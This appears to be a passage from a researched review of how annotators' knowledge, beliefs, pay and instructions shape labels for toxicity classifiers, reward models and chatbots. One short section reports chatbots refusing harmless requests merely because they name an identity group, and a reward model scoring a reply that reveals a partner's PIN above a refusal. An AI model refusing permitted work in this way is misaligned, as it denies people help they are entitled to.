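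The instructions also differed. The students learned a detailed procedure that included considering alternative meanings, while the residents relied on their own understanding of aggression. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, changing only the instructions greatly changed how much annotators agreed. A cleaner design would have given the Chicago definitions to two more residents, or let two students use their own judgement.

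### The labels that trained the detector

Blandfort and colleagues counted a post as aggressive if at least one annotator, student or resident, labelled it that way. This gave them 457 aggressive posts, instead of the 185 that a majority vote would have given. They chose the rule because the system was meant to pick out posts for social workers to read, and they thought a majority vote might miss important ones. With two students and two residents, a post that only the residents recognised has two votes out of four, so a rule that required more than half would normally drop it. But under the rule they used, a single misclick, or a middle finger that only one student found aggressive, is enough to make a post count.

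The best detector for aggression used only the images. About half of the posts it flagged had a tick, and it flagged 62% of the posts that did. In a separate test with objects that people had marked by hand, removing hand gestures from the detector's input lowered its F1 by 0.13, while removing handguns lowered it by 0.10. The model had therefore learned at least some of what the residents knew. A detector trained on the students' labels would probably have made little use of gestures, but nobody trained one to check.

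Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) ran that kind of comparison in *ModelCitizens*, a collection of 6,822 posts about groups such as Muslims, women and Black Americans. For each post, three members of the group discussed and three outsiders rated how toxic it would be to that group, and the two sets of raters disagreed on 27.5% of posts. They then trained copies of the same language model on different sets of labels and tested them against the group members' labels.

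| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.3% |
| Outsiders | 72.3% |
| Majority of both | 74.9% |
| Group members | 75.2% |

The choice of annotators thus made a difference of about three points, and the test favoured models trained on group members' labels. The outsiders tended to err in the opposite direction from the Chicago students, marking more posts as toxic overall than group members did, although they more often missed harm in posts about Asian people. A developer therefore can't correct outsiders' labels by assuming that outsiders always see too little harm.

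Recruiting people by identity does not guarantee different labels either. One of the two Chicago students was African American, like both residents. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 people to rate how harmful ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender were. Half had direct experience of the topic, such as having migrated, and their average ratings were not detectably different from the others'. A short guided conversation about the annotators' own lives before labelling raised the average from 2.78 to 3.12 on a five-point scale. The experiment was small and used artificial posts chosen to be ambiguous, but it suggests that selecting annotators by identity or background is a weak substitute for finding people with the specific knowledge the Chicago residents had.

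### When non-experts match experts

Untrained people do very well on other tasks. The best-known evidence is *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008), which compares workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk with experts on five language tasks. Ten workers labelled each item, and the 21,690 labels cost $25.82 in total.

| Task | Ten workers combined | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
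| Rate six emotions in news headlines | 0.67 average correlation with experts | 0.58 for a single expert |
| Rate how similar two words are | 0.952 correlation with earlier ratings | 0.958 in an earlier study |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 89.7% correct | Experts agreed on 91% to 96% |
| Decide which of two events came first | 94% correct | None available |
| Choose the meaning of "president" | 99.4% correct | 98% for the best program |

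On average, four workers together matched one expert on the headlines. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but nine were needed for surprise, and ten fell slightly short for fear. In the "president" task, the workers' vote differed from the expert label only once, when nine of the ten workers correctly rejected a label that made the president of Egypt the head of a company.

Snow and colleagues also trained a simple program to predict the emotion ratings of new headlines. For five of the seven ratings (six emotions and an overall positive or negative score), the program did better when trained on one worker's rating per headline than when trained on a single expert's ratings. They suggest that several workers contributed to each set of worker ratings, so their personal leanings partly cancelled out, whereas a single expert's leanings affected the whole training set. All of the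 programs were weak, with average correlations of 0.14 for those trained on workers' ratings and 0.12 for those trained on experts' ratings.

The tasks partly explain the success. People who read English know what "president" means and which headlines are sad, but most don't know what a particular gesture means on a particular street in Chicago. The headline ratings were also judged by correlation, which doesn't change if someone rates every headline 20 points too low. Correlation could therefore miss the main difference between the students and residents, which was how much aggression they saw overall.

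Snow and colleagues could improve some of the workers' votes with a small set of expert labels. From these they estimated how often each worker says yes when the right answer is yes, and how often when it is no. A yes from that worker then counts as

log [P(worker says yes | answer is yes) / P(worker says yes | answer is no)],

and a no gets a weight in the same way. A worker who answers at random gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong counts against the answer he or she gives. The method raised accuracy by about four points for the sentence task and three for the order of events. It assumes that, once the right answer is fixed, one worker's mistakes reveal nothing about another's.

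Even with perfect weights, this method could do little to correct the Chicago students' labels. On about 93% of posts, neither student ticked aggression, but at least one resident had ticked it on about one in five of those. Because the students' aggression labels are identical on all these posts, no weighting formula can pick out the ones they misunderstood. A developer would have to ask someone else or use the content of the posts.

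*Measuring complex constructs in large-scale text with computational social mixed methods* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that whether crowds match experts may depend on whether annotators can see a feature in the text or have to infer it. A layperson can spot a phrase such as "because of", which marks the cause of an illness in a medical text, but inferring what the text doesn't state often takes background knowledge.

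Annotators' lack of knowledge sometimes shows up as disagreement, although the Chicago students' unfamiliarity with gestures did not. For *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change* (2021), 60 undergraduates tried to sort claims into categories and agreed little (their average kappa was 0.19). Part of the problem was a menu that listed all 82 claims at once, and splitting it into three shorter menus helped. The researchers also concluded that annotators needed to know a good deal about climate science, and recruited 30 volunteers who did.

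General professional training is not always enough either. *Factors affecting the labelling accuracy of brain MRI studies* (2023) compares classifiers trained to tell normal brain scans from abnormal ones. The classifier trained on labels from neuroradiologists, who specialise in such images, reached an F1 score of 0.90, while the one trained on labels from a physician outside radiology reached 0.76. Whether a brain scan is abnormal is less open to interpretation than whether a post is offensive, so this gap is easier to attribute to the labellers' skill.

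### Students, experts and language models

In Chicago, the students had training in the project's definitions. In *The Moralization Corpus* (Becker, Sommer and colleagues, 2025), a collection of German texts, the students had less experience with the project than the other annotators. The project counts a passage as moralizing if it uses a moral value to support an explicit or implicit demand, for example that people should give up meat because animals suffer. Five people judged 150 passages: the project's leader, two doctoral researchers with more than a year on the project, and two student assistants with a few months. All five people and five language models were given the same detailed instructions.

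The students marked 23% to 24% of the passages as moralizing, compared with 38% on average for the three experts and 59% for the models. The experts also agreed with one another more than the students did. Becker and colleagues think their definition of moralizing is wider than the everyday one, and that people learn to apply it as they get to know the project. If so, the students shared an error by the project's standard, though an outsider might see nothing wrong with their labels. "Expert" here means someone who has learned the project's definition, and one of the three experts led the project.

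Even these experts' judgments varied. After several rounds of review, the team had labelled 73 of the 150 passages (49%) as moralizing in the corpus. When the experts judged the passages again, their average was well below that.

The students' labels matched the models' labels more closely than the experts' did, even though the students marked the fewest passages and the models the most. This may be because the students mainly noticed obvious cases. Becker and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on surface cues such as moral vocabulary, while people caught more of the implicit cases. If the students mostly marked passages with such cues, the models would have marked nearly all of those passages and many others. A developer who judged these annotators by how closely they matched the language models would have ranked the students above the experts.

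## Hate-speech labels and the beliefs of the people who gave them

The Chicago residents knew the area, so they saw threats that the students missed. Annotators who understand a post equally well can still label it differently because of their beliefs about race, free speech or swearing. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured such beliefs and compared them with the same people's ratings of how offensive and how racist posts were. They asked annotators for their own views of the posts and gave them no definition to apply.

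For their first study, the researchers picked 15 short posts by hand. Five expressed prejudice against Black people. Five were in African American English, a family of dialects common among Black Americans but not limited to them, and contained neither prejudice nor swearing. The last five contained swearing but insulted nobody, such as a complaint about mosquito bites. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 641 people in the United States rated every post and then answered questions about their attitudes. About 85% were white and 13% Black, and liberals outnumbered conservatives two to one.

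One questionnaire measured what the researchers call racist beliefs, meaning denial of racial inequality or resentment of minorities. The table gives correlations between attitudes and ratings, with a dash where there was no reliable link.

| | Anti-Black posts rated racist | African American English rated racist | Swearing rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | 0.09 | – |
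| Conservative politics | −0.44 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | – | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | – | – |
| Traditional values | −0.24 | – | 0.25 |

Racist beliefs were associated with about a third of the variation in ratings of the anti-Black posts and less than 1% of the variation for the posts in African American English, as measured by squared correlations. No attitude was reliably linked to how offensive people found the posts in African American English.

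The annotators' race was less strongly related to their ratings than their beliefs were. Black annotators rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white annotators rated them 3.59. That gap is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, compared with 0.51 for racist beliefs. Black and white annotators did not detectably differ in their ratings of the dialect posts.

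A second study was more like an ordinary labelling project. In it, 173 annotators rated 571 posts from existing datasets, and each post was rated by two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators. Annotators with racist beliefs again saw less racism in anti-Black posts. This time, conservatives also rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. However, these posts could contain swearing and reclaimed slurs, and the link between conservatism and racism ratings more than doubled on posts with one reclaimed slur, so some of the apparent reaction to the dialect may be a reaction to certain words.

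Both studies found only correlations. Researchers can't randomly assign beliefs to annotators, and upbringing or age could shape both a person's beliefs and their ratings. In the 15-post study, annotators also answered the attitude questions after the posts, so the posts may have influenced their answers.

Sap and colleagues then compared the annotators' ratings with the scores of Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector from Google's Jigsaw unit. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of annotators low in them (0.17). The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers call this part a pilot. The comparison also can't show that Perspective learned anyone's beliefs, because the researchers didn't know what the people who labelled its training data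 believed.

Race made more difference in POPQUORN, a dataset from *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023). For one part of the dataset, 262 annotators whose sex, age and race matched the US population rated 1,500 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. Black annotators rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than white annotators. People aged 60 to 64 rated them 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults, while men's and women's ratings did not differ.

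White annotators' average ratings correlated at 0.66 with the comments' existing scores, while those of Black and Asian annotators correlated at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens infer that white people probably gave most of the original ratings. But the sample mirrored the US population, so the averages for Black and Asian annotators came from far fewer ratings per comment. That would lower their correlations even if all the groups held the same views.

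POPQUORN also includes a reading test, on which annotators with graduate degrees did better than those who had only finished high school. Groups can differ on questions that have right answers, so a gap between groups does not by itself show that their values differ.

### From stereotypes to a classifier's mistakes

In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023), Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues tried to trace bias from annotators through a dataset to a classifier. They first surveyed 857 American adults, half Democrats and half Republicans. Participants rated how friendly, helpful, peaceful and intelligent they thought a typical member of each of eight groups was. The groups included Muslims, immigrants and communists. The first three ratings made up a warmth score, and the intelligence rating alone measured competence.

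The participants then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group, as hate speech or not. Earlier annotators had disagreed a lot about these posts. The participants had only a one-sentence definition of hate speech, and Röttger and colleagues' experiment suggests that people with so little guidance rely on their own views.

People who thought a group was more competent labelled more of the posts about it as hateful. Each extra point on the eight-point competence scale went with 3% more hate labels, or about 23% more from the bottom of the scale to the top. Each point also went with 25% lower odds of disagreeing with other participants. How warm people thought the group was made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that novice annotators protect groups they respect and tend to ignore attacks on groups they don't.

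The researchers next analyzed the whole Gab Hate Corpus, which has 27,665 posts. Its 18 annotators were psychology undergraduates who had studied a manual and passed a test on about thirty messages. The researchers estimated society's stereotypes, rather than the students' own, by measuring how closely words for competence and warmth are associated with each group's name in Wikipedia articles.

The students disagreed more about posts on groups with low scores for competence or warmth, which fits the result for novices. But in contrast to the novices' labels, the students' majority vote marked posts as hateful more often when the group scored low for competence. The researchers offer two explanations. The students' training had stressed the harm that hate speech does to marginalised groups, and most of the annotators were young, educated and liberal. The posts also differed. The novices saw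 the same number about each group, while in the corpus some groups may attract more hateful posts, in which case many of the students' labels could be right.

Finally, the researchers trained three types of classifier on the students' majority labels, 100 times each, holding back a random fifth of the posts for testing each time. All three flagged harmless posts as hate speech more often when the group in the post scored low for warmth or competence. One type flagged every harmless post that contained "bisexual", but only 3% of those that contained "Buddhist". The hate speech that the classifiers missed showed no consistent pattern across the three types.

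All of these links are correlations, and stereotypes were measured differently for the novices and the corpus. Two of the classifiers were built on language models trained on large amounts of general text, and may have learned their stereotypes from that text. The third only counted words and had no such training, yet it raised false alarms about the same kinds of groups, so the labelled posts must be enough to produce the pattern. Biased labels could explain this, but so could a group's name appearing mostly in posts that really are hateful, which would teach a classifier to treat the name itself as a sign of hate. The test also took the students' majority vote as correct, so some of the classifiers' apparent mistakes on groups that divided the students may be mistakes in the vote.

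### When annotators learn the likely dialect

An experiment that changes what annotators know can better separate cause from correlation. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) ran one for *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They first examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers, using a program that estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English. This estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the other.

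Classifiers trained on these labels learned the association. The first wrongly labelled 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of inoffensive tweets in English more typical of white users. For the second classifier and the label "abusive", the figures were 26% and 4.5%. The problem was not visible in overall accuracy. The first classifier was right about 94% of the tweets in African American English and 88% of the others, presumably because most of the African American English tweets in that collection were labelled "offensive".

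The bias carried over to other tweets. Among tweets from users who had stated their race, the first classifier labelled those by African Americans "offensive" about 1.5 times as often as those by white users. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

None of this proves that the original labels were wrong. The first collection came from searches for terms in a hate-speech database, so its dialect tweets may be unusual, and the researchers assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. They therefore ran an experiment in which separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers labelled the same 1,351 tweets but were given different information. Each tweet received five answers in each condition. One group saw only the tweet,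 another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often each group answered "yes", rather than "maybe" or "no", about tweets in African American English.

| What annotators saw | Offensive to you | Could offend anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Likely race of the author | 18.0% | 30.1% |

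The drop from 26.9% to 23.2% could be due to chance, but the other changes are too large for that. This is good evidence that the extra information caused annotators to apply the label less often. It is less certain that it also made the labels better. Some annotators may have corrected a shared error after realising that a word was friendly in that dialect. Others may have worried about seeming prejudiced, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had no reference labels from speakers of the dialect, and they did not train a classifier on the new labels to see whether it produced fewer false alarms.

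### Training the same model on different groups' labels

Researchers can see how much the choice of annotators affects a model by training copies of it on labels from different groups. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) had three groups of Americans rate the same 25,500 comments from news sites. The groups were African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control group of people who were neither. Each comment got five ratings from each group.

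The groups' ratings were similar on average. The control group's odds of calling a comment toxic were about 4% lower than the LGBTQ group's and not reliably different from the African American group's. The gaps were wider for threats, where the control group's odds were 18% lower than the LGBTQ group's and 29% lower than the African American group's.

Some larger disagreements cancelled out in these averages. All five control annotators rated a sarcastic comment that a man was "not brown enough" to count as a terrorist as toxic, and none of the African American annotators did. The ratings were reversed for a comment pointing out that a killer was black and his victims white. On about 12% of comments, the control and African American averages were at least one point apart on a four-point scale. With five ratings per group, some gaps of that size will arise by chance, and there was no second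 control group to show how many.

Goyal and colleagues then trained one classifier on each group's labels. The table gives the AUC on three test sets (higher is better).

| Test set | Control labels | LGBTQ labels | African American labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic comments | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The LGBTQ group's labels produced the best classifier on two tests and the worst on the third, so no group's labels were best on every test. The scores also depend on who labelled the tests. A general crowd labelled Civil Comments, so a classifier that had learned to disagree with that crowd would lose points. Members of the groups under discussion labelled *ModelCitizens*, so that test favoured classifiers that agreed with them.

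Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, ran a similar comparison with models that write replies. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's replies to prompts about gender. The chatbot had no safety filtering, so many replies were objectionable. They then trained seven small language models on these ratings by direct preference optimisation, which uses people's preferences without a separate reward model. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups.

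Training on women's ratings made replies about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than training on men's. Replies scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher after training on white participants' ratings than on Black participants'. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by about 24 points, so whose ratings the models learned from mattered, but much less than whether they had this training at all.

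Each participant rated only five of the 1,761 replies, so two groups' training sets also contained partly different replies. This could have affected the results even though they were consistent across seven models, because all seven learned from the same ratings. The description "less emotionally aware" is also based on scores from an AI model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Black participants had rated the original replies *more* emotionally aware than white participants did, and they might have scored the models trained on their ratings differently from GPT-4o-mini.

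### Dialect and opinion in reward models and chatbots

Bias in a reward model can spread further than bias in a filter, because the reward model's scores shape everything a chatbot learns to write. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, both in the original mainstream English and in a rule-based program's translation into African American English. Every model picked the better reply less often in translation, by an average of four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but in the translation it scored the reply that gave away the PIN higher.

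All 17 models also scored replies in mainstream English above their African American English translations, even when the prompt was in African American English. Awkward translation may explain some of this, since reviewers who spoke the dialect had rated one translation tool's output as only moderately natural. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts without machine translation, nine models scored African American English higher, six scored mainstream English higher and two showed no clear difference. Those texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score.

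Answering in mainstream English isn't necessarily a fault. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. A reward model's failure to recognise the better reply is harder to defend. Mire and colleagues did not examine the annotators behind the reward models, but they found that the training data contains little African American English, which could lower the models' accuracy even if no annotator was prejudiced.

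Reward models also seem to share preferences about politics and society. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares the scores these models give to opinion-survey answers with the responses of different social groups. The models consistently favoured some groups' opinions and ranked the groups in a similar order (rank correlation 0.67).

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that finished chatbots can refuse a harmless request merely because it names a prominent identity group. The same chatbots often protected well-represented racial and religious groups better than disabled people. The refusals resemble the mistakes of the classifiers that flagged harmless posts about bisexual people, but they can't be attributed to annotators without more evidence. Pretraining, written policies and labels from AI models could all contribute.

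### The dispute over majority votes

Developers often settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote. This is reasonable because many odd labels are careless. Of the 1,228 people Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues first recruited, 371 failed simple checks on whether they had understood the definition of hate speech. Voting protects a dataset from such annotators as long as they are a minority and their mistakes are largely independent.

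Dissenting annotators also aren't always the people a post attacks. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, those who saw the least racism in anti-Black posts tended to hold racist beliefs, and a developer who preserves every dissenting view preserves theirs too. Members of the same social group also disagree with each other. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within their groups at only 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, so a developer would have to take a vote within a group to get a single "Black view" or "conservative view". Coyne (2026) adds in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that majority rule is the default way to settle disagreements, and that many people think it gives even the losing side a reason to accept the result.

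Critics reply that the result depends on who votes. Suppose 13% of annotators are Black, as in the 15-post study, and a developer randomly assigns three annotators to each post. About 66% of posts then get no Black annotator, and Black annotators form a majority on fewer than 5%. If most of the other annotators misread a phrase that Black annotators understand, the majority label will nearly always reflect the misreading. Adding annotators from the same pool would make this worse, as with the students who missed hints of suicidal thinking.

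Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, argue that the judgments of people whom a statement may demean should carry special weight. The statement would hurt them, and they probably know most about that kind of harm. The Chicago residents had such knowledge. Munir and colleagues criticise statistical methods that treat annotators as noisy sensors of a single truth, because these methods can count differences in values as errors.

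Sometimes annotators disagree and neither side has made an error for a majority vote to correct. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a case where 60% of annotators prefer direct replies and 40% prefer careful caveats. A chatbot trained on the majority's choice becomes direct with everyone. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept for people who lose one vote and win the next. A small group that sees a slur differently from everyone else may lose every time.

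Ali and colleagues tested several ways of combining the ratings of each reply. All of them made the trained models less toxic, but by different amounts.

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One annotator's rating | 0.146 |
| Only replies with full agreement | 0.039 |

Voting seems to discard useful information. Keeping every rating gives a model about three times as many training examples, but the extra examples don't seem to fully explain its success, because averaging leaves one rating per reply and did nearly as well. The five-point scale may have put voting at a disadvantage, since three annotators can easily choose three different points. Annotators disagreed about roughly 85% of replies, so keeping only the unanimous ones left very little data. The test also measured how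 toxic the replies were, not how well they suit people who lost the vote.

### Choosing one behaviour for everyone

A developer who must choose one behaviour for its model can start by deciding what the labels are for. Coyne describes three roles for annotators. They may apply the developer's policy to cases its staff have no time to read. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or, as a representative sample of the public, they may have the authority to decide what the system should do.

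A majority vote is reasonable if annotators stand in for the developer, because a split vote is then noise. It can also be reasonable for questions of fact that the annotators are qualified to answer. If the aim is to learn what a community thinks, the percentage is the answer, and reducing it to yes or no loses that information. If the annotators have authority, the right method depends on what would be fair. Coyne recommends splitting a labelling job into separate questions and treating each according to its purpose. A developer might take a majority vote on whether a post breaks a written rule against threats, ask the people a word refers to whether it insults them, and record the percentages of opinion on how blunt a chatbot should be.

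The wording of the question should also fit the annotators' role. The developer should ask annotators who stand in for it about company policy, and ask those who report on a community what most people would find offensive. It can also give annotators context, such as a tweet's likely dialect, and keep every individual label so that a later change of method doesn't require new ones.

For posts that mention a social group, Goyal and colleagues recommend getting ratings from members of that group. Where this is too expensive to do for every post, a model can help choose which posts to send them. Fleisig and colleagues trained one model to predict which group a post targets and another to predict how individual annotators would rate it. Giving the second model annotators' demographics and their answers to a short survey about online life cut its average error for a single rating from 0.88 to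 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 4. Survey answers alone helped as much as demographics alone, so a developer may not need to collect sensitive details such as sexual orientation. An error of 0.69 is still too large for predictions to replace real ratings, but developers can use them to pick posts for closer human review.

Some conflicts will remain after all this, and the developer then has to decide how much weight to give each group. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) proposes weighting annotators' preferences to match a demographically representative panel. This corrects for a group that is missing from the pool, but a group that makes up 20% of the public still gets only 20% of the weight.

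Suppose a blunt reply satisfies 90% of the majority and 20% of a minority that makes up a fifth of the population, while a gentler reply satisfies 70% and 60%. The blunt reply scores higher on a representative average, satisfying 76% of people overall compared with 68% for the gentler one. A developer who prioritises the worst-served group would choose the gentler reply, because it satisfies 60% of the minority rather than 20%.

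MaxMin-RLHF follows the second rule by training a separate reward model for each group. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) find in *SharedRep-RLHF* that this method performs poorly when the worst-served group is a minority. Their alternative also learns from what the groups' preferences have in common, and its replies won up to 20% more often in comparisons.

Any such rule needs a list of groups, and the choice of groups matters as much as the calculation. If the list includes people who see nothing wrong with anti-Black posts, a rule that protects the worst-served group could end up protecting that group.

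## Pay, instructions and working conditions of annotators

Annotators' labels also depend on what a developer pays them, what instructions it gives them and how long they have for each item. There is mixed evidence for the common belief that low pay causes careless labels, partly because "higher pay" can mean a larger fixed payment or a bonus for accuracy, and because pay affects who takes the job as well as how hard they work. There is stronger evidence that clear instructions improve labels.

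### Rules, standards and a bonus

*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) tested instructions and a bonus together. The study recruited 307 people in Europe and North America through Prolific, a website for paid research tasks. About a quarter had labelled data before. Everyone saw the same 100 photographs of building entrances and decided whether each entrance was barrier-free for a person in a wheelchair.

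The researchers borrowed the legal distinction between rules and standards. A rule settles most cases in advance, as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour does. A standard, such as a ban on "excessive speed", leaves more to the judgement of whoever applies it. One group of annotators got only the standard that wheelchair users must be able to get in without another person's help. Another group got clear rules: no steps, no doorstep higher than 2 cm, and no ramp without a handrail. A third group got incomplete rules, which left out the height limit and the handrail.

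The researchers also offered half of the annotators a £3 bonus if eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. The last column below is the average time per image divided by accuracy.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per image | Seconds per correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague standard | 74.9% | 2.56 | 3.42 |
| Clear rules | 85.6% | 2.95 | 3.45 |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 | 3.16 |
| Bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 | 3.92 |

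Clear rules raised accuracy by 10.7 percentage points, or 14%. The group with incomplete rules reached only 76.8%, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the details those rules left out. The bonus raised accuracy by 1.9 points, or about 2%, although the paper's introduction gives 3%. Annotators with clear rules and a bonus did best, at 86.7%. The abstract gives 87.5% for this group, but the results and discussion use the lower figure.

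The bonus made a statistically significant difference only for annotators with clear rules. Those annotators were also the only ones whose accuracy rose noticeably when they took longer, probably because looking longer at a ramp doesn't help much if an annotator doesn't know that it needs a handrail.

Laux and colleagues conclude that rules were a cheaper way to raise accuracy than bonuses. Annotators with clear rules took 15% longer per image than those with the standard, but they made so many fewer mistakes that the time per correct label hardly changed. Annotators with a bonus took 27% longer than those without one, and could earn two-thirds more than the base payment of £4.50. The comparison leaves out the cost of writing the rules, which a developer pays once however many images it has. If a developer pays by the image, annotators are not paid for the extra time that careful work takes.

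The experiment did not test low pay, because everyone got the same base payment. It also isn't clear what the annotators thought that payment was. The paper describes it as £4.50 for completing the study, but the bonus group was told it was £4.50 per hour. Labelling took less than five minutes on average, so at an hourly rate the base payment would have come to about 35p, and the bonus would have been more than eight times as large. The bonus was also fairly easy to win, since someone who was right 75% of the time, about the average with the vague standard, would have won it about half the time without extra effort.

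*Better pay, clearer guidance* (Laux et al., 2025) argues that AI developers have an economic reason to make instructions clearer and raise pay. Its experiment supports the argument for clearer instructions well, but on pay it shows only that one accuracy bonus had a small effect.

### From wheelchair ramps to chatbot replies

One of the researchers had created the answer key by labelling the photographs using the clear rules, which drew on German building codes, so annotators who received those rules had the same criteria as the answer key. Annotators who received only the standard had not been told about handrails, and could have looked carefully at a ramp without one and still accepted it. Part of the 14% therefore measures whether annotators knew the definition, rather than how careful or skilled they were. Laux and colleagues acknowledge this objection, but reply that people with the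 clear rules still made mistakes, and that a range of interpretations is undesirable when judging accessibility.

The annotators, like the students who confirm too readily, tended to label inaccessible entrances as accessible. With the vague standard, they recognised about 86% of the accessible entrances but only 60% of the inaccessible ones. Clear rules raised these figures to about 95% and 76%. By the formula from the students' example, if the errors were spread evenly, a classifier trained on the first group's labels would approve any type of entrance with more than about a 22% chance of being accessible. Clear rules would raise this threshold to about 37%, which is still too low.

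A developer with a written policy on appropriate replies is in a similar position to the researchers with their building codes. Röttger and colleagues' experiment on hate speech also suggests that detailed guidelines help, since they greatly increased agreement there and a short definition did not. But legal scholars expect rules to be worthwhile mainly when cases are frequent and alike, and replies to bereaved people vary much more than building entrances, which are alike in the features that matter.

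In the student example, the instruction "Acknowledge the death" works like a rule, because an annotator can check for it. "Respond to any sign that the user is in danger" is closer to a standard, because the annotator has to recognise the sign. The developer could instead list warning phrases, such as a wish to be with a dead relative. The students would then catch those phrases but might miss a hint that nobody had listed. A counsellor might do better with the standard, and Laux and colleagues note that standards leave more room for expertise.

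Developers can combine general standards with detailed rules. Laux and colleagues describe how Facebook publishes standards that forbid things such as glorifying violence, and gives the people who review posts more explicit, unpublished instructions. But detailed instructions can't show whether the policy is a good one. For example, a rule might tell annotators to label ramps without handrails as inaccessible, even though wheelchair users might find many of them usable.

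### Why studies of pay disagree

Two early experiments on Mechanical Turk, by Mason and Watts in 2009, suggested that higher pay increases the quantity of work but not its quality. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they were no more motivated than workers who earned less. But paying workers by quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

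According to the review *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*, Litman and colleagues (2015) found that pay did not significantly affect the internal consistency of American workers' survey answers. Internal consistency is how well answers to related questions fit together, which is different from whether they are accurate. Among workers in India, consistency rose slightly with pay above the minimum wage and fell slightly with pay far above it, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

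Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that higher pay can improve work, and their experiments help explain why others saw no effect. In one, 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers each looked for 20 spelling mistakes planted in an article, for a basic payment of $0.50. Workers who were guaranteed another dollar found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those who were not. Workers who could earn the dollar only by finding 75% of the mistakes that others found did equally well, and cost an average of $0.97 each instead of $1.50. In a follow-up, a bonus of five cents made little or no difference.

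The researchers then compared four tasks, using the time that workers spent as a rough measure of effort.

| Task | Did workers who took longer do better? | Effect of a possible $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Find spelling mistakes | Yes, 0.42 more mistakes per minute | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Spot differences between pictures | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | More correct answers |
| Copy out handwriting | No | Little or none |
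| Write down accented speech | No | None detected |

Workers already copied 95.2% of the handwritten words correctly, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75.4% of words right with accented speech, but apparently could not make out the rest however hard they tried. More care would help a student who clicks the wrong button on a simple reply, just as it would help someone who skips a spelling mistake. It would probably not help a student who doesn't recognise a hint of suicidal thinking, whose difficulty is more like that of the workers listening to an unfamiliar accent.

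Ho and colleagues offer a simple model of how a worker decides how good a job to do. The worker chooses the quality *q* that gives the largest value of

p × P(basic payment | q) + b × P(bonus | q) − c(q),

where *p* is the basic payment, *b* is the bonus and *c(q)* is the cost of the effort. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses. Clients on Mechanical Turk can reject poor work, in which case the worker earns nothing and loses reputation. Raising *p* should therefore improve work if workers think that better work is more likely to be accepted. It should do little if the task is easy or if workers already know how much effort is enough, and Ho and colleagues think this explains the earlier results.

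To test the idea, they told some workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee the basic payment. When no bonus was offered, these workers found 1.5 fewer mistakes than workers without the guarantee. But the published averages imply that workers with the guarantee also found about 1.5 more mistakes if they were promised the extra dollar, which the model doesn't predict. The workers may have doubted the guarantee, or felt that better pay deserved better work.

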